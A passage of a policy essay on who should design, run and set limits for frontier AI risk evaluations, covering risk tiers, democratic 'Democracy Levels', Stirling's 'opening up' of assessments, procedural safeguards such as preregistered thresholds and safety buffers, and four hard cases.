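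| The AI company | Expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest, less oversight |

For each test, they first ask who has the skills, money, model access and classified information needed to develop it. They then choose among the capable candidates by speed, independence and how easily a government could detect a bad test. If a danger is close and no adequate test exists, speed matters most. If the danger could greatly harm outsiders, public bodies should play a larger part. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*, had found a similar pattern in nine auditing regimes, where public bodies tended to do more when risks were high and information was sensitive.

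Under these rules, a government institute would write a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because the work may need classified information and deep access to the model. The government would fund several third parties to develop trials of whether a model helps people who use only unclassified information, and perhaps also require companies to develop tests. Some of the memo's authors worked for Apollo Research and SecureBio, which could receive such funding. This is a conflict of interest, though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

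This method helps divide up task design, but it can start only after someone has named a risk, so a government can't use it to decide whether to study biological weapons or emotional dependence on chatbots. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies publish guidance on which risks matter most, though they warn that very specific guidance could discourage evaluators from trying anything else.

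### Letting society set the limit and companies do the measuring

The same Oxford group also brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss risk tiers, which are categories of expected harm with the responses to each fixed in advance. For example, a 1% chance of some serious harm might be acceptable but a 5% chance might not. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the discussion.

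One proposal would leave the decision about how much risk is acceptable to governments and public deliberation. Companies would then assess their own models, because they have the most expertise, and outside auditors would check the work. Government institutes would supply information about attackers, which companies are badly placed to collect.

This division fits the argument that people who bear a risk should have a say in its size. But Caputo and colleagues leave open how society would choose its limit. They mention surveying the people affected or inferring from people's behaviour which risks they already accept. A survey would need to be designed carefully, because the form of a question can greatly change people's estimates of unlikely disasters. The experts at the meeting agreed that the current mix of company, government and third-party work was probably not the best, but were unsure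 what the right mix would be.

### Who should solve which problem

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists 39 unsolved problems and names the groups best placed to work on each. It names developers for 37 of the problems, regulators for 13, and affected people or civil society groups for six.

| Problem | Groups named |
|---|---|
| Covering unintended uses and foreseeable misuse | Developers' security teams, security experts from other fields, independent researchers |
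| Tying the limits on acceptable risk to actual harms | Developers, standards bodies, researchers, affected members of the public |
| Keeping risk comparable when companies use different baselines | Developers, researchers, outside evaluators, standards bodies, intergovernmental bodies |
| Finding unknown risks | Developers' technical teams, researchers, outside evaluators |
| Making outside assessment truly independent | Outside evaluators, regulators, researchers |

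For acceptable risk, the list surprisingly includes developers but not regulators. Ziosi and colleagues also point out that in American aviation the regulator, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The two positions are compatible because the list covers who should solve the problem, not who should make the decision. Even if a developer's safety team is very good at turning a limit into something testers can use, that doesn't entitle it to choose the limit.

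### How far a company has handed over a decision

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for measuring how much power a company or government has given to a democratic process, such as a citizens' assembly. Their Democracy Levels run from 0 to 5:

- **Level 0:** The company decides alone.
- **Level 1:** The process gives advice on a question that the company chose.
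- **Level 2:** The process produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it under rules fixed in advance.
- **Level 3:** The decision is binding.
- **Level 4:** A binding process starts automatically under set conditions, such as when a new model is ready for release.
- **Level 5:** Democratic bodies also control when and how such processes happen.

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's 2023 exercise on principles for a chatbot at about Level 1, and NASA's asteroid forums would also be at Level 1. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about individual posts, reaches Level 4 on those posts, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. A high level therefore doesn't ensure that the public is represented, and it can be dangerous if the participants are badly informed. The case for handing over a decision is strongest when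 it has large effects on outsiders who can't avoid them. Ovadya and colleagues give the example of the safety standard a model must meet before release.

The scale mostly measures who has the final say, not who writes the questions. If NASA's forums had been at Level 3, participants could have forced the agency to collect a boulder, but they couldn't have voted to cancel the mission. The panel at a Danish consensus conference writes its own questions, although it can only advise. Citizens clearly gain control over when and how the questions arise only at Level 5, and even then only within an agreed subject.

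### Opening up and closing down

Any of these arrangements could still produce a single official answer to a single official question. Stirling's *"Opening Up" and "Closing Down"* (2008) distinguishes assessing a technology from committing to a decision about it. An assessment closes down debate if it gives a single verdict, and opens it up if it shows how the verdict changes with the question and the assumptions. Both expert analysis and public participation can do either. Adding citizens doesn't automatically open up an assessment, because a citizen panel that has to reach a consensus may hide as much disagreement as a committee of scientists.

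Stirling (2010), in *Keep it complex*, illustrates the problem with 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Individual reports often sounded certain, but together their ranges overlapped so much that they could support almost any ranking of the technologies. The choice of question can matter just as much. Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, notes that regulators may ask what would be best, what would be safe enough, or merely whether a product is no worse than current practice, and that each question can lead to a "radically different" answer. An AI developer that compares its model with a competitor's is asking the third question.

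The usual objection to giving decision-makers a range of answers is that they need one. In 1999 Stirling and colleagues mapped how leading science advisers ranked policies on GM crops under different assumptions. Civil servants told Stirling that the results would be "absolutely no use", but Mo Mowlam, the responsible minister, welcomed them. This is only one anecdote, and it comes from Stirling himself. He also argues that decisions still get made, but that their political content becomes easier to see. That argument is persuasive for a minister, whom voters can remove, but less so for a company, which could act on the most convenient answer.

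### Five procedural devices

Some simple rules would make assessments more open without settling who should be in charge.

The least demanding proposal is to publish a statement of what an assessment covers and what it leaves out. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should have to state and defend the assumptions behind their tests. Risk managers in other industries keep a register of risks, which should also record its scope, its assumptions and every change. METR described what its Frontier Risk Report left out, and Anthropic's policy requires each risk report to explain the choice of threat models. But a list of untested dangers might help an attacker, and it could be used in court as evidence that a company knew about a danger and ignored it. The statement would also miss any exclusions its writers hadn't thought of.

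Developers could also report results under several baselines, as Anthropic did in February when it rated both marginal and total risk. Adding a baseline to a trial with human participants can be expensive. Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million for two groups, so a third group of the same size would add about $950,000 if costs rose in proportion to the number of people. The developer must also say beforehand which baseline will trigger safeguards, because otherwise it could pick one after seeing the results.

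Developers publish thresholds but can reword them, as Anthropic did with its threshold for automated research. Fixing thresholds before testing prevents this. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest requiring companies to register their internal safety tests in advance, as Active Site did voluntarily with its main measure. Caputo and colleagues would add a safety buffer that grows with the measurement error and the severity of the risk. With a 20% buffer, a company would act on a threshold of 2 once its estimate reached 1.6, and Anthropic's private figure of 1.97 would have been well above that. The EU Code requires such a margin, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out. A buffer causes more false alarms, and a threshold fixed too early may turn out to measure the wrong thing.

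Giving outsiders a right to add questions would deal more directly with harms that an assessment leaves out. The EU's scientific panel has a limited version of this right through its alerts, which it can issue only when it already suspects a specific risk. An unlimited right would be unworkable. If 20 groups each added a question that took as much work as METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, answering them would keep about 12 people busy for a year. Competitors and campaigners could also use the right to cause delays. A workable version might allow one or two extra questions a year and let the developer refuse a question only if it published its reasons.

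The Bank of England's reports on interest rates routinely explain why individual committee members disagreed. Britain's 2003 scientific review of GM crops also set out its members' differences. Stirling, a member of the review, thinks this helped supporters and critics work together because neither side had to win. Setting out disagreements in this way would have improved the account of the staff survey in Anthropic's February report.

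People who put their dissent on record can suffer for it. The GM review's minutes describe covert attempts to damage Stirling's career. Anonymity would protect dissenters but make it harder for readers to judge their expertise.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the proposals to four difficult situations. No proposal explicitly covers all four, so some entries are reasonable interpretations of the proposals' general rules.

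| Case | Sorting tests | Risk tiers | Open problems | Democracy Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A threat that can be described only in secret | A government institute | Government sets the limit and supplies information, company assesses | Developers' security teams, outside experts | People with access to the secret, within any limits the public has set |
| A threshold only weeks away | Whoever is quickest, often the developer | The company, following responses fixed in advance | Developers, regulators, standards bodies, evaluators | A public process that starts automatically, at Level 4 |
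| A harm that no list contains | Nobody until someone names it | The company's risk managers | Developers' technical teams, researchers, evaluators | Nobody, unless the process has a broad enough subject |
| Risks that fall mainly abroad | Probably an institute in the developer's country | Unclear which society sets the limit | Affected people and intergovernmental bodies, among others | Whichever population the organiser chooses |

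Sorting tests by who should write them gives the clearest answer when the threat is secret. A government institute has staff with security clearance, so it can write the test without telling a company or a citizens' panel how the attack works. But one institution would choose the question, run the test and keep the result, and outsiders couldn't tell if it had left out something embarrassing. Thurnherr and colleagues also warn against exaggerating the need for clearance, since much of the work on biological risk doesn't require it. Under risk tiers, the government could tell a company how many groups are attempting attacks without revealing how it knows, but the company would have to trust a number it couldn't check.

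When a model is weeks away from a risk threshold, letting whoever is quickest write the test favours the developer, which already has the model and has the most to lose from an alarming result. Risk tiers set in advance would work better because they would already settle how to respond, but someone has to set them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, governments aimed to define the point at which risks from frontier AI would be severe. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), no single authoritative set of thresholds had followed by January 2026.

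A public process would struggle to meet the same deadline even if it started automatically, because quick citizen exercises still take weeks. So the public would have to choose the rule long before a particular model came close to it.

Most of the proposals fail for harms that aren't on any list. Thurnherr and colleagues expect unknown risks to emerge and recommend regular reviews, but their criteria can't be used to assign a test for a harm nobody has described. A safety buffer doesn't help either, because it allows for error in measuring a known risk. Their preference for funding several third parties is more useful. If each of five teams had an independent 10% chance of noticing a new harm, the chance that at least one would notice it would be 41% (1 − 0.9^5). That chance would be lower if the teams had similar backgrounds and therefore similar blind spots.

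Ziosi and colleagues name only technical specialists for finding unknown risks, which seems too narrow. Stirling points out that the first warnings about damage to the ozone layer and about mad cow disease came from outside formal risk assessment. Users may also be the first to notice a new harm from chatbots. But a vote may not draw attention to it, as the low ranking of attachment to chatbots in 2023 suggests. A right to add a question would help more, because a few worried people could use it without persuading a majority.

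The last case is already partly real. Ziosi and colleagues report that language models tend to be less safe in languages with little training text. If a model refused dangerous requests in English but often answered them in a language few people in the regulating country speak, voters there would have little reason to demand a test in that language. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with frontier developers could run critical tests for institutes elsewhere, which would help with access and skills. But the testing institute would still answer to its own government, and many countries have no institute to request a test.

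A democratic process could include people from many countries, and a company could agree to be bound by the result even where no single government could require it. The organiser would still choose whom to invite. The World Commission on Dams, an independent body sponsored by the World Bank and the World Conservation Union, proposed a better rule for that choice. According to a paper from the STEPS Centre, a British research centre, the commission wanted everyone whose rights were involved or who bore the risks to take part, including downstream communities that had been ignored in earlier projects.

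That rule would work well for speakers of a neglected language, because an organiser can identify and invite them. It would be less useful for a pandemic, which could harm people in every country. Governments would have to agree on a limit for a risk that widespread, and a country that hosts a leading developer could refuse.
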